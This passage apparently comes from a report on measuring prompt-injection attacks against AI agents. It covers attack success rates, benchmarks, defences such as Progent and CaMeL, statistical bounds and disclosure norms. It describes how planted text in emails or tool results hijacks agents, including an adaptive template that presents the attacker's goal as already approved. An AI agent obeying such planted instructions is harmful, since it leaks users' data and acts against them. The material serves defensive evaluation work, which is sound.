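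### A weak agent can look safe

An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent both tries to follow the planted instruction and manages to carry it out:

ASR = (share of trials in which the agent tries) × (share of those attempts it completes)

Suppose a small open-weight model tries to forward the bank's message in 60 of 100 trials but completes only 20% of those attempts because it gets most of the tool calls wrong. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 12%. A capable model that tries in only 15 trials and completes 80% of those attempts has the same ASR, although it follows the injected instruction a quarter as often. If the employer replaced the small model with one that tried just as often but completed 80% of its attempts, the ASR would rise to 48%.

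The same arithmetic distorts tests of defences. If a defence reduces the number of attempts from 60 to 10, the ASR will be 2% on the small model and 8% on a more capable model that is equally likely to follow injected instructions. The defence prevents the same number of attempts in both cases, and the ASRs differ only because the small model fails more often at the attacks it attempts.

AgentDojo helps to expose this problem by running each attacker goal separately. Another option is to test only cases where an attack is known to work on the undefended model. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH did this with Qwen3-4B, as described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). They chose 40 tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model, so if an attack failed after retraining, the reason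 could not just be that the task was too hard. The results therefore apply to known weak spots and overstate the average risk.

A third approach is to count attempts as well as completed attacks. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a test of agents connected to business software, includes partly executed attacks in its ASR. It also reports a joint score that requires the attack to fail and the user's task to succeed, so an agent cannot score well merely by being incompetent. The Arena reduces the problem by starting the agent in the middle of a task and requiring it to take one specified action. However, the agent must also hide what it did, which may bring some of the problem back because writing a convincing false account takes skill.

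### Recent open-weight models

How much an agent's lack of skill matters depends on which open-weight model a paper uses. The best ones are not far behind closed models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks.

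The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by test. On GPQA Diamond, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. An agent's work is probably more like PortBench than GPQA Diamond, because it involves a long series of dependent steps.

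Many defence papers use models far below this level. Qwen3-4B, the model in the test by the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers, has about 4 billion parameters. Before retraining, it finished only 61.86% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack present. Small models take little compute to retrain, which is a good reason to develop a defence on them, but it doesn't justify stopping there when much more capable weights are available to download.

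CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 for resistance to hijacking, in a simulated workspace with email, calendar and documents. It first tried 31 public attacks, using a separate set of cases to choose the best one for each model, attacker goal and document type. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated search for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the American closed ones. The search covered one attacker goal and one place for the planted text, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

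The security company F5's index for July 2026 seems to contradict this. F5 scored GLM-5.2 at 46.58, well below the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B at 81.13 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08 (higher is more secure). But the index combines prompt injection with jailbreaks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, so a model can plausibly do badly on one and fairly well on the other.

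Gray Swan has since started a public tracker of such tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These rates are based on several attempts, so they are not comparable with the Arena's. But they show how quickly a ranking can change, since an earlier Gemini model came last in the Arena.

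Government testers have paid more attention to what new open-weight models can do for an attacker than to how easily someone can hijack them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks. UK AISI and the American CAISI also studied a newer model in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Comparisons between open and closed models often include extra safeguards only on the closed side. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) ran the b3 benchmark on 31 models and found the closed ones generally more secure, but they note that closed services usually include extra safeguards, while they tested the open-weight models without them. CAISI's hijacking test has the same imbalance, which is realistic for a company that hosts a downloaded model without adding protection. The Arena compares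 the models themselves more fairly because its filters were off.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the best open-weight model on b3, scoring close to the GPT-5 models and better than the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage, because Bazinska and colleagues collected their attacks on seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and kept those that worked best across the seven. Model size made no meaningful difference to security on b3, but turning on reasoning improved it for most models.

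### Which defences should carry over

Whether a defence works on another model depends largely on where it sits.

A defence trained into a model exists only in that model's weights, so protecting another model the same way means repeating the training, which requires access to its weights. When Chen and colleagues moved the Meta-SecAlign training recipe from Llama to Qwen, the security benefit held up but the gain in utility did not. Defences that add wording to the prompt also depend on the model, because they work only if it follows that wording. The attack search by Nasr and colleagues got past spotlighting, one such defence, about twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on GPT-5 Mini.

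A detector that scans tool results before the agent receives them should carry over better, because it classifies a given text the same way whichever model the agent uses. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, tested a small detector with the closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It lowered the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on all three.

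Even so, the detector will not reduce the ASR by the same amount on every model. Without the detector, the ASR was 81% on Gemini 3 Flash but only 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a 75-point reduction is impossible on the latter. Agents also respond differently to texts that a detector misses. AutoDojo's attacks on agents protected by PIGuard succeeded about six times as often with GPT-4o-mini as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

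A detector's faults, like its benefits, carry over to other models. PromptGuard caused utility to collapse under attack on AgentDyn, and the same happened in the Qwen3-4B test, where the agent finished only 16.19% of user tasks under one attack, according to Help Net Security. If an attacker finds wording that the detector misses, the text reaches every agent behind that detector.

A probe of hidden states is an exception because it works only on the model it was trained on. To use it with an agent built on a different model, the operator has to run the probe's original model alongside the agent.

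Rules enforced in ordinary code are the most likely to carry over to other models. A block on messages to outside addresses holds whether the request comes from Qwen or from Opus. Utility still has to be measured again, because a weaker model may be unable to finish its work within the rules. Some systems of this kind, such as Progent, also use a language model to decide which permissions to grant, and that part depends on the model as much as any prompt does. Dziemian and colleagues cite the spread of successful attacks across model families as a reason to restrict what agents can do instead of relying on training alone.

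### Testing closed models as well

Researchers who claim that a defense protects commercial agents should test it on some of them, even though the provider may later retire the model version they tested. Other laboratories can repeat the tests on open-weight models, while the tests on closed models show whether the effect extends to a model that people use in commercial agents.

Researchers can most easily test a defence on a closed model by replaying attacks they found on an open-weight model. If the closed model is as resistant as Opus 4.5, however, almost none of these attacks will work, and any defence placed in front of it will appear nearly perfect. The researchers therefore need to run the same attacks on the closed model without the defence. If the ASR is already close to zero, the test can't show whether the defence works, and they have to search for new attacks against the closed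 model itself. This takes more work than replaying old attacks, but a few dozen cases would be more informative than hundreds of replays that fail with or without the defence.

iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests. Outsiders can only partly check these results, because the provider may have tested with its filters on or off, and customers may not be able to get the same configuration. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of several closed models with the outer safeguards disabled, while the public versions have them enabled.

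Outsiders also cannot see which attacks a developer has trained on. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave the participating laboratories the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones, to help them improve their next models. If one of those models then scores well on similar attacks, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new attacks.

Government tests do not rely on the developer's claims, but they can be just as hard to repeat. CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark private, and Dingeto and Leeney run their main scenarios only through a channel that returns overall rates without the individual transcripts. This secrecy keeps the test material out of training data. If the model is open-weight, the one useful option for outsiders is to attack the same weights with a test of their own. Another laboratory could do this with GLM-5.2, because CAISI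 downloaded the model from Hugging Face, recorded that it used the 8-bit version, and ran it on its own servers.

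## How far a measured attack rate supports a security claim

In a hypothetical example, the makers of an email filter called MailShield say that it "protects AI agents against prompt injection". They tested it on AgentDojo with one open-weight model. The benchmark's standard attack failed in all 629 cases with the filter on. An adaptive search succeeded in 72 of 80 cases without the filter and in 12 of 80 with it. Without an attack, the agent finished 78 of the 97 user tasks with the filter off and 73 with it on. These are good results, but the makers' claim covers much more than they tested.

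### Rewriting an overbroad claim

A claim that stays within its evidence has this form: this defence, on these model snapshots and tasks, against an attacker with this access, knowledge and budget, had this attack success rate (ASR), with this uncertainty and this utility. The makers of MailShield can rewrite their claim in five steps:

1. Replace "protects" with what they counted. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 12 of 80 cases (15%), compared with 90% without the filter.
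2. Replace "AI agents" with the agent they tested, which was Llama-3.3-70B at a named commit and precision, using AgentDojo's tools on 80 of its cases.
3. Replace "prompt injection" with the attacker they simulated. He could write text into one tool result, knew how the filter worked, saw the agent's output after each attempt and had up to 200 attempts per case.
4. Add the uncertainty. For 12 successes in 80 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 24%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments.
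5. Add the utility, which fell from 80% to 75% with no attack present.

The new claim is that an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B with the MailShield filter carried out the attacker's goal in 12 of 80 AgentDojo cases (15%, 95% interval 9% to 24%), compared with 72 of 80 without the filter, when the attacker knew how MailShield worked and had up to 200 attempts per case. The claim also includes the filter's effect on utility without an attack, which fell from 80% to 75%.

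The makers may also report the standard attack's 629 failures as a separate claim about a static attack. That claim needs a measure of uncertainty too.

### No successes in 629 trials

An attack with a true success rate above zero can still fail in every trial of a test. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 629 failures in a row is (1 − p)^629. This chance is 5% when p is 0.475%, so any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 0.475%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 3/629, or 0.48%.

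Papers often report an attack success rate (ASR) of zero without an upper bound. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B on easy AgentDojo tasks as 4.24%, with a range of 2.42% to 6.67%, but gives its best retrained version 0.00% with no range. All the percentages fit 330 trials, so the upper bound for that version is about 0.9%. The next-best version had an ASR of 0.91%, or 3 successes in 330. If the two versions had the same true rate, all three successes would still fall on the next-best version one time in eight. The results therefore give little support to the paper's claim that the last training step slightly improved security.

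The bound for MailShield is also too low, because AgentDojo's cases are not independent. The 629 cases combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. Each of the six goals in the workspace suite recurs in 40 cases, and if the agent can't carry out a goal, the attack fails in all 40. If the outcome depended only on the attacker's goal, the test would contain 27 independent results and the upper bound would be about 11%. If it depended only on the user task, there would be 97 independent results and the bound would be about 3%. All the cases also use the same attack wording, so a filter that has learned to recognise that wording will block the attack in every case.

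Even 629 independent cases would not bound an adaptive attacker's success rate. The calculation assumes that tested and future attacks are drawn at random from the same collection, but an adaptive attacker searches for attacks that succeed. This is how Meta-SecAlign could have an ASR of about 2% in one test and 96% in another.

An attack success rate of zero can also depend on a single setting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test in which the model operates a computer through its screen. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario never succeeded when step-by-step reasoning was on, but succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios when it was off. These percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, in which case zero successes would only put an upper bound of about 20% on the true success rate. Anthropic treated the zero rate as a sign that the test had become too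 easy and said it would develop stronger attacks.

Journalists sometimes claim more than a measured attack rate supports. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran that test in its Cowork product, with ten attempts per scenario and its strongest safeguards on: probes that check incoming tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share in which an attack would succeed is 2.3%.

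With safeguards, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but this is weak evidence about the safeguards because attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios without them. The results for the older Opus 4.8 are better evidence, since the same safeguards reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 81 to 1. Anthropic gives no utility figure alongside these results.

### What repeated attempts add

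Attackers can usually try more than once. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. They come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the Arena contest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

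If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k, or 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower because the cases differ in difficulty, so attempts on the same case tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of cases and no chance on the rest, the rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, about 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured.

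A hundred attempts are too few to show that the other 37% of cases never break, since they might break once in 10,000 attempts. The chart therefore can't predict how an attacker with thousands of attempts would fare, just as a single-attempt rate can't predict how an attacker with a hundred would.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the three rates to a coding test, but Anthropic's coding test had different results. The table includes Anthropic's coding results, along with newer results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several partners. The last column assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Its values for Opus 4.5 in coding and for Opus 5 are approximate because the single-attempt rates are rounded.

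| Model and test | Single attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured ASR | ASR if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, launch chart | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, launch chart | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, reasoning on | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners chose because they worked on several models. The attacks are written in advance, so they don't adapt after a failure. An attacker who does adapt could succeed more often than a prediction that treats attempts as independent would suggest. The testers also reached other companies' models through public services, which may include filters. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which, according to its *System Card* (2026),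 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document.

The number of attempts also changes how large a model's lead appears. On the launch chart, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 2.7 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but only 1.5 times as often with a hundred. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model", but the chart covers only four other models, two of them Anthropic's own. The chart's label, "prompt-injection style attacks", also does not make clear whether the rates include jailbreaks and direct injections, which Gray Swan tested as well.

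### Rates with different denominators

The attack success rate (ASR) can be much higher when counted per scenario than per attempt. In the coding test for Opus 5 with reasoning on, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. About 45 attempts succeeded, a per-attempt ASR of 0.56%. Those successes came from 13 scenarios, a per-scenario ASR of 32.5%. The per-scenario rate is more relevant to a company facing a persistent attacker.

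The two measures can even give opposite results on whether a safeguard helps. When Anthropic added its injection probes to Claude Mythos 5, the per-attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but someone who saw only one measure could still report an improvement or a setback.

Other studies use different denominators again:

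| Test | What counts as one trial | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | One user task paired with one attacker goal | 629 |
| Adaptive test in *SecPO* | One chosen pair, with a search for an attack that works | 80 |
| The Arena contest | One participant's attempt, which also had to stay hidden in most scenarios | About 272,000 |
| Opus 4.5 in a browser | One attack that the model came across | Varies by model |
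| Opus 5 in a browser | One attempt, or one scenario with ten attempts | 1,290 or 129 |

*SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, measures attack success rates on two different sets of tasks. Its static test covers every task in AgentDojo's four environments. Its adaptive test uses 80 pairs, built from only 16 user tasks and 14 attacker goals. Of these pairs, 48 come from the workspace environment and none from the banking environment. The difference between the two attack success rates therefore reflects the choice of tasks as well as the strength of the attack.

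Some reports reverse the scale. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better.

Attack rates may not be comparable even when they are measured over the same number of attempts. After 200 attempts per scenario in the coding tests, attacks had broken 10.0% of scenarios on Opus 4.5 and 32.5% on Opus 5. This difference does not show that Opus 5 is less secure. Both tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which the company keeps improving, so Opus 5 probably faced stronger attacks. Shade had also developed its attacks for the Opus 5 scenarios on earlier models, not on Opus 5 itself, so the result does not show how well attacks developed on Opus 5 would work. A security claim limited to what was tested has to include the version of the attacking program and the models on which it developed its attacks.

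### A small reproduction of Progent

Progent enforces its rules with ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and, by default, can update them after reading tool results, so text planted in those results could influence the rules. Progent's developers reported that it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also attacked the update step and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

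In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of the same general type, and they describe the study as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They paired the first eight user tasks from AgentDojo's bank, chat and workspace environments with every attacker goal, which gives 160 cases, and ran the whole experiment three times. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step the user had already approved, so that the rule-writing model would permit it.

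| Measure | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The undefended ASR of 25.8% shows that the standard attack can hijack this agent, so Progent had attacks to prevent. It is a poor estimate of the risk to any other agent, partly because it averages results from three very different environments. Without the workspace environment, the mean ASRs would be 38.7%, 6.3% and 3.9%.

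The workspace results provide no evidence about Progent's security, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The agent could carry out only three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so at most 24 of the 48 cases could have succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues examined a typical run, in which the agent read the planted text and ignored it. They suggest that small agents tend to resist injections when the user only wants information. This may be true, but even if the cases were independent, no successes in 24 would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of about 12%.

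The fall in the attack rate from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops most of these attacks on these tasks. It does not confirm the original 1.0%, because the developers used GPT-4o to write Progent's rules, while the reproduction used Qwen2.5-7B for that as well.

The 2.6% success rate shows only that this template failed to beat Progent. It does not show that adaptive attacks are weaker than static ones or that Progent withstands them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the template's gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Running the template on the undefended agent would have tested this, but the study did not do so. If the template succeeded only 5% of the time there, the 2.6% would be little evidence that Progent is effective.

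A stronger attack seems to succeed more often. Ma and colleagues report that AutoDojo's search reached an attack success rate of 7.7% against Progent, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier method. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the LaunchSafe test, which used different models and cases. But the same search reached 52.4% without a defence, and the drop to 7.7% is better evidence for Progent than the handwritten template provides.

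Narisetty and colleagues report a mean ASR of 2.6% ± 0.04 under the adaptive attack, where 0.04 is the standard deviation across three runs. Each run used the same 160 cases, so the standard deviation measures how much the ASR varies between reruns, not how much it would change with different tasks. On the 40 chat cases, Progent's ASR of 10.8% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points even if the cases are independent. The 0.04 is also small partly by chance, because the bank and chat ASRs each varied by more than a percentage point but in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the mean.

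With a weak model writing the rules, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and Progent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. In the workspace, utility fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, although there were no successful attacks to prevent. These results do not show how much utility would fall or how many extra calls Progent would need with GPT-4o writing the rules, or how many tasks the agent would finish with no attack present.

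### A guarantee by design: CaMeL

All the rates so far come from a sample of attacks. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues instead argue from the structure of the system that certain attacks must fail however the attacker words them.

Suppose the office worker asks her agent to send the meeting notes to the address in her manager's latest email. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

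1. A language model that sees only her request writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, fetch the notes, send them.
2. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with the people who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy.

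Planted text in the email cannot add a step that forwards the bank's message, because the program is already fixed. It can still make the second model return the attacker's address. The label would show that the address came from an email, and the policy could then block the message or require the office worker's approval.

CaMeL guarantees that planted text cannot cause a tool call that is missing from the program or forbidden by the policy. This guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, the labels are correct, the policy forbids the harmful actions, and the interpreter has no exploitable bugs. Narisetty and colleagues consider the labels especially fragile. For example, if someone tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text into her request, the system will treat that text as trusted.

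CaMeL's designers also state that the guarantee does not cover attacks whose only effect is on text, such as a planted sentence that makes a summary misleading. It also does not fully cover side channels, which reveal information through a system's behaviour instead of its messages. For example, if a program opens a web page only when the bank's message mentions an overdue payment, the page's owner can learn about the payment from the visit alone. The designers built two working side channels against their own system, one of them based on errors that an attacker can trigger.

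Some tasks require the agent to act on outside text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. CaMeL then asks the user to approve the action. An attacker can try to deceive the user, who may also stop reading the approval requests if there are too many.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The lack of successful attacks is useful evidence that the code works as designed, but CaMeL's security guarantee does not depend on it. The loss of utility depends heavily on the tasks, since CaMeL completed none of those in AgentDyn.

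They also object that researchers have tested CaMeL and similar systems mainly with static attacks. This objection has little force where CaMeL's guarantee applies, because rewording an injection cannot change a program that has already been written. It is much stronger for the guarantee's assumptions and exclusions. A determined attacker would look for side channels, gaps in the policy and users who approve actions too quickly, and AgentDojo's standard attack tests none of these.

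### Whether bounded claims are too narrow to be useful

The office worker's employer might find the rewritten MailShield claim accurate but useless. The employer's agent runs on a different model with different tools, and a real attacker will not stop at the 200 attempts the researchers made. If every result applies only to the exact conditions of its test, no published result will apply to the employer's agent.

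A measured attack success rate does not predict how many attacks will succeed in practice, which could be more or fewer. Anthropic warns that determined attackers with enough time will probably do better than its tests of Opus 4.5 suggest. But in its card for Opus 5, it notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

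But the evidence is no broader when the claim omits its conditions. Stating them shows the employer which parts of the test to repeat. If its agent uses another model, its engineers can run the adaptive search on that model with and without MailShield. If the agent can also pay invoices, they can add test cases that involve payments. They would learn more about their own agent from a few dozen such cases than from the slogan.

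A bounded rate can also help the employer decide what the agent may do. Suppose each planted email has an independent 0.2% chance of success. An attacker who sends 500 will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%. The chance is lower if the attempts tend to fail together, and higher if the attacker learns from failures. The employer might accept this risk for an agent that only drafts replies, but not for one that can transfer money without approval. Willison similarly advises developers to design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will eventually trick the model. Transfers that the company could not reverse need a limit enforced in ordinary code, however low the filter's ASR is.

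## Rules for reporting vulnerabilities and publishing attack research

After the adaptive search, the makers of MailShield, the hypothetical email filter, had attack texts that got past it in 12 cases. Another laboratory would need those texts to check the result, but an attacker could copy them. Software security has a routine for deciding who learns of a flaw and when, and several conferences include parts of it in their rules for authors. But the routine is meant for flaws that someone can repair, and nobody knows how to repair prompt injection as a whole.

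### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung et al., 2026) describes three options for a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software. She can tell only the maker and never publish, which keeps attackers uninformed but lets the maker ignore her. She can publish everything immediately (full disclosure), which pressures the maker but exposes users until a fix is ready. Or she can tell the maker privately and set a date for publication.

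*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) traces full disclosure to the early 2000s, when software makers often delayed publication or threatened to sue the researchers who reported flaws. People first called the compromise between researchers and software makers "responsible disclosure". The industry now prefers "coordinated disclosure" because the older name implied that anyone who published in another way was irresponsible.

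Coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The researcher finds a flaw and tests it, on a dummy application or on the real product.
2. She works out how to trigger it reliably, so that the maker can see it too.
3. She identifies who can act on it. This may be the supplier of a faulty component, the developer of the product, the platform that distributes it or a government agency, such as the BSI in Germany or CISA in the United States.
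4. She sends them a report and answers their questions.
5. The maker releases an update, and she publishes the details after an agreed delay or when her deadline runs out.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release an update and publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the release. Makers can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, makers get 7 days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to makers, allows 120 days.

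The delay protects only users who install the update in time. In a 2022 analysis by the security company Rapid7, more than half of the widely exploited flaws came under attack less than a day after disclosure. Koch and colleagues also cite research in which flaws with a published update attracted more attacks than flaws that were still secret or were public without an update. An update can show attackers where the flaw was, so even a well-run disclosure puts users who install the update late at risk.

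### Preamble's report to OpenAI

One of the first reports of prompt injection followed this routine. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company found that instructions inside a text could take over a GPT-3 model that was supposed to classify the text, and emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble published the exchange on 22 September, 142 days after the first email.

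This account comes from the company itself, which has an interest in being known as the discoverer. The company published it when prompt injection was already in the news, and says it wanted to set the historical record straight. The dates are still useful for testing the routine. OpenAI had more time than Project Zero or the Zero Day Initiative would normally allow, and more than four years later attacks still work on its models, as Gray Swan's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

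### Where the routine fits prompt injection badly

Changing a few lines of code may be enough to fix a vulnerability in ordinary software. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that a weakness in a language model may be part of how the model works, or may require prohibitively expensive retraining to fix. The developer can train the model to ignore the reported text, but that falls far short of fixing the weakness itself. If someone had privately reported AgentDojo's standard attack to OpenAI, the company could have truthfully called it fixed in GPT-5 Mini, although adaptive attacks still succeeded against that model in most cases.

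The third step, finding out who can act, is also harder. If an injection hijacks an agent built on Llama, Meta could retrain the model, the agent's developer could restrict its tools, and a company hosting the model could add a filter. The same injection may also work on other companies' models, as the Arena contest showed. Lent and colleagues note that researchers can test more models by buying computing time, but someone still has to write to the recipient of each report and answer questions.

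The maker of an open-weight model can release an update, but old copies stay in use, and some popular models no longer have anyone maintaining them. Lent and colleagues call disclosure for open-weight models an open question. They recommend that researchers make their best effort to warn the model's provider or hosting platform, and give 60 to 90 days' notice before publication wherever coordinated disclosure is possible.

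If no repair is coming, the notice period can still give others time to limit the damage from an attack. The agent's developer could require approval for outgoing messages, and the employer could disconnect the agent from the company's bank account. That would justify waiting a few weeks to publish, but not waiting until the maker declares the problem solved.

Some flaws in agents do fit the old routine. If CaMeL's interpreter had a bug that let a forbidden tool call through, its developers could fix the code. Lent and colleagues mention a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models, that let attackers run their own code on the machine. They also describe how Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a closed model, told OpenAI, and published only after the company had reduced the risk.

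Under the norms of security research, researchers normally need consent to test someone else's web service, but not to test software on their own machines, including models whose weights they have downloaded. A laboratory that attacks its own copy of Llama, using an invented mailbox, cannot accidentally expose a real customer's email.

### Whether every successful injection needs a private report

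Some security researchers reject private reporting for ordinary injections. In April 2025, Bargury's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* objected to makers' programmes that ask researchers to report successful injections privately. He argues that blocking one text does little for users, because someone will find another, often on the same day, and that calling the problem fixed gives users false confidence. In his view, an agent's exposure to injection results from how much power its maker gave it, and customers can't judge that choice unless they see what goes wrong.

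Bargury would still report mistakes in an agent's architecture. For individual injections, he proposes the practice used for malware. Someone who finds a new Windows virus shares it with other defenders as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

Bargury is right that blocking a single text achieves little, because an adaptive search can quickly find a replacement. The comparison with malware is weaker. As he notes, defenders usually share the malware's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which lets others recognise an exact copy but not rebuild the malware. A hash of an injection would be just as safe to share but almost useless, because changing one word produces a completely different hash. To help others recognise variants, a researcher would have to publish the wording, which is the attack itself.

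Customers also don't need the attack's wording to make an informed choice. They could see the danger from a recording of the agent forwarding the bank's message, or from a success rate reported with the attacker's budget. Bargury's argument about informed choice is therefore a strong reason to publish the finding quickly, but a weaker reason to include a working attack text.

A private report can help even when a weakness can't be completely fixed. With Anthropic's safeguards, for example, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in almost no browser scenarios. If researchers delay publication briefly and tell a model's maker about a new kind of attack, the maker may be able to add it to such safeguards or to the next model's training.

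How much a private report helps depends on the attack. If the attack works on a product in use and exploits something the maker can change, telling the maker before publishing could protect users. Delaying publication probably protects nobody if the attack is another rewording of a known one, tested on a downloaded research model. The hard cases are new techniques that work on many products, because early warning is most valuable for these but the most makers need to be warned.

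### Where to send a report

According to Lent and colleagues, most companies that sell access to a model have a channel for outside bug reports. Some pay for these reports through a bounty programme, whose scope determines which flaws qualify. For a model from a smaller group, Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the researchers who wrote its paper or opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face. Issues on these sites are normally public, so posting a working attack in one discloses it in full. The first message should therefore only ask for a private contact.

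If a flaw affects many makers, or its maker no longer exists, the researcher can report it to a computer emergency response team (CERT), an organisation that passes reports to those affected. Contest organisers can play a similar role, as Gray Swan did when it passed the Arena's attacks to the participating laboratories.

A flaw in a particular product may also receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. This works well for a bug in one version of an agent's code, but less well for a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, which has no single location and isn't limited to certain versions. Koch and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers treated these identifiers as a sign of important work. This puts papers on weaknesses that have no clean fix at a disadvantage.

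### The Menlo Report

The deadlines govern when to publish. For the wider question of whether an experiment is acceptable at all, security researchers usually turn to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the ethics of medical research to computing and has four principles, which could apply to the MailShield tests as follows:

- **Respect for persons.** People should be able to decide whether to take part. The makers should use an invented mailbox, or ask the office worker before they plant attacks in hers.
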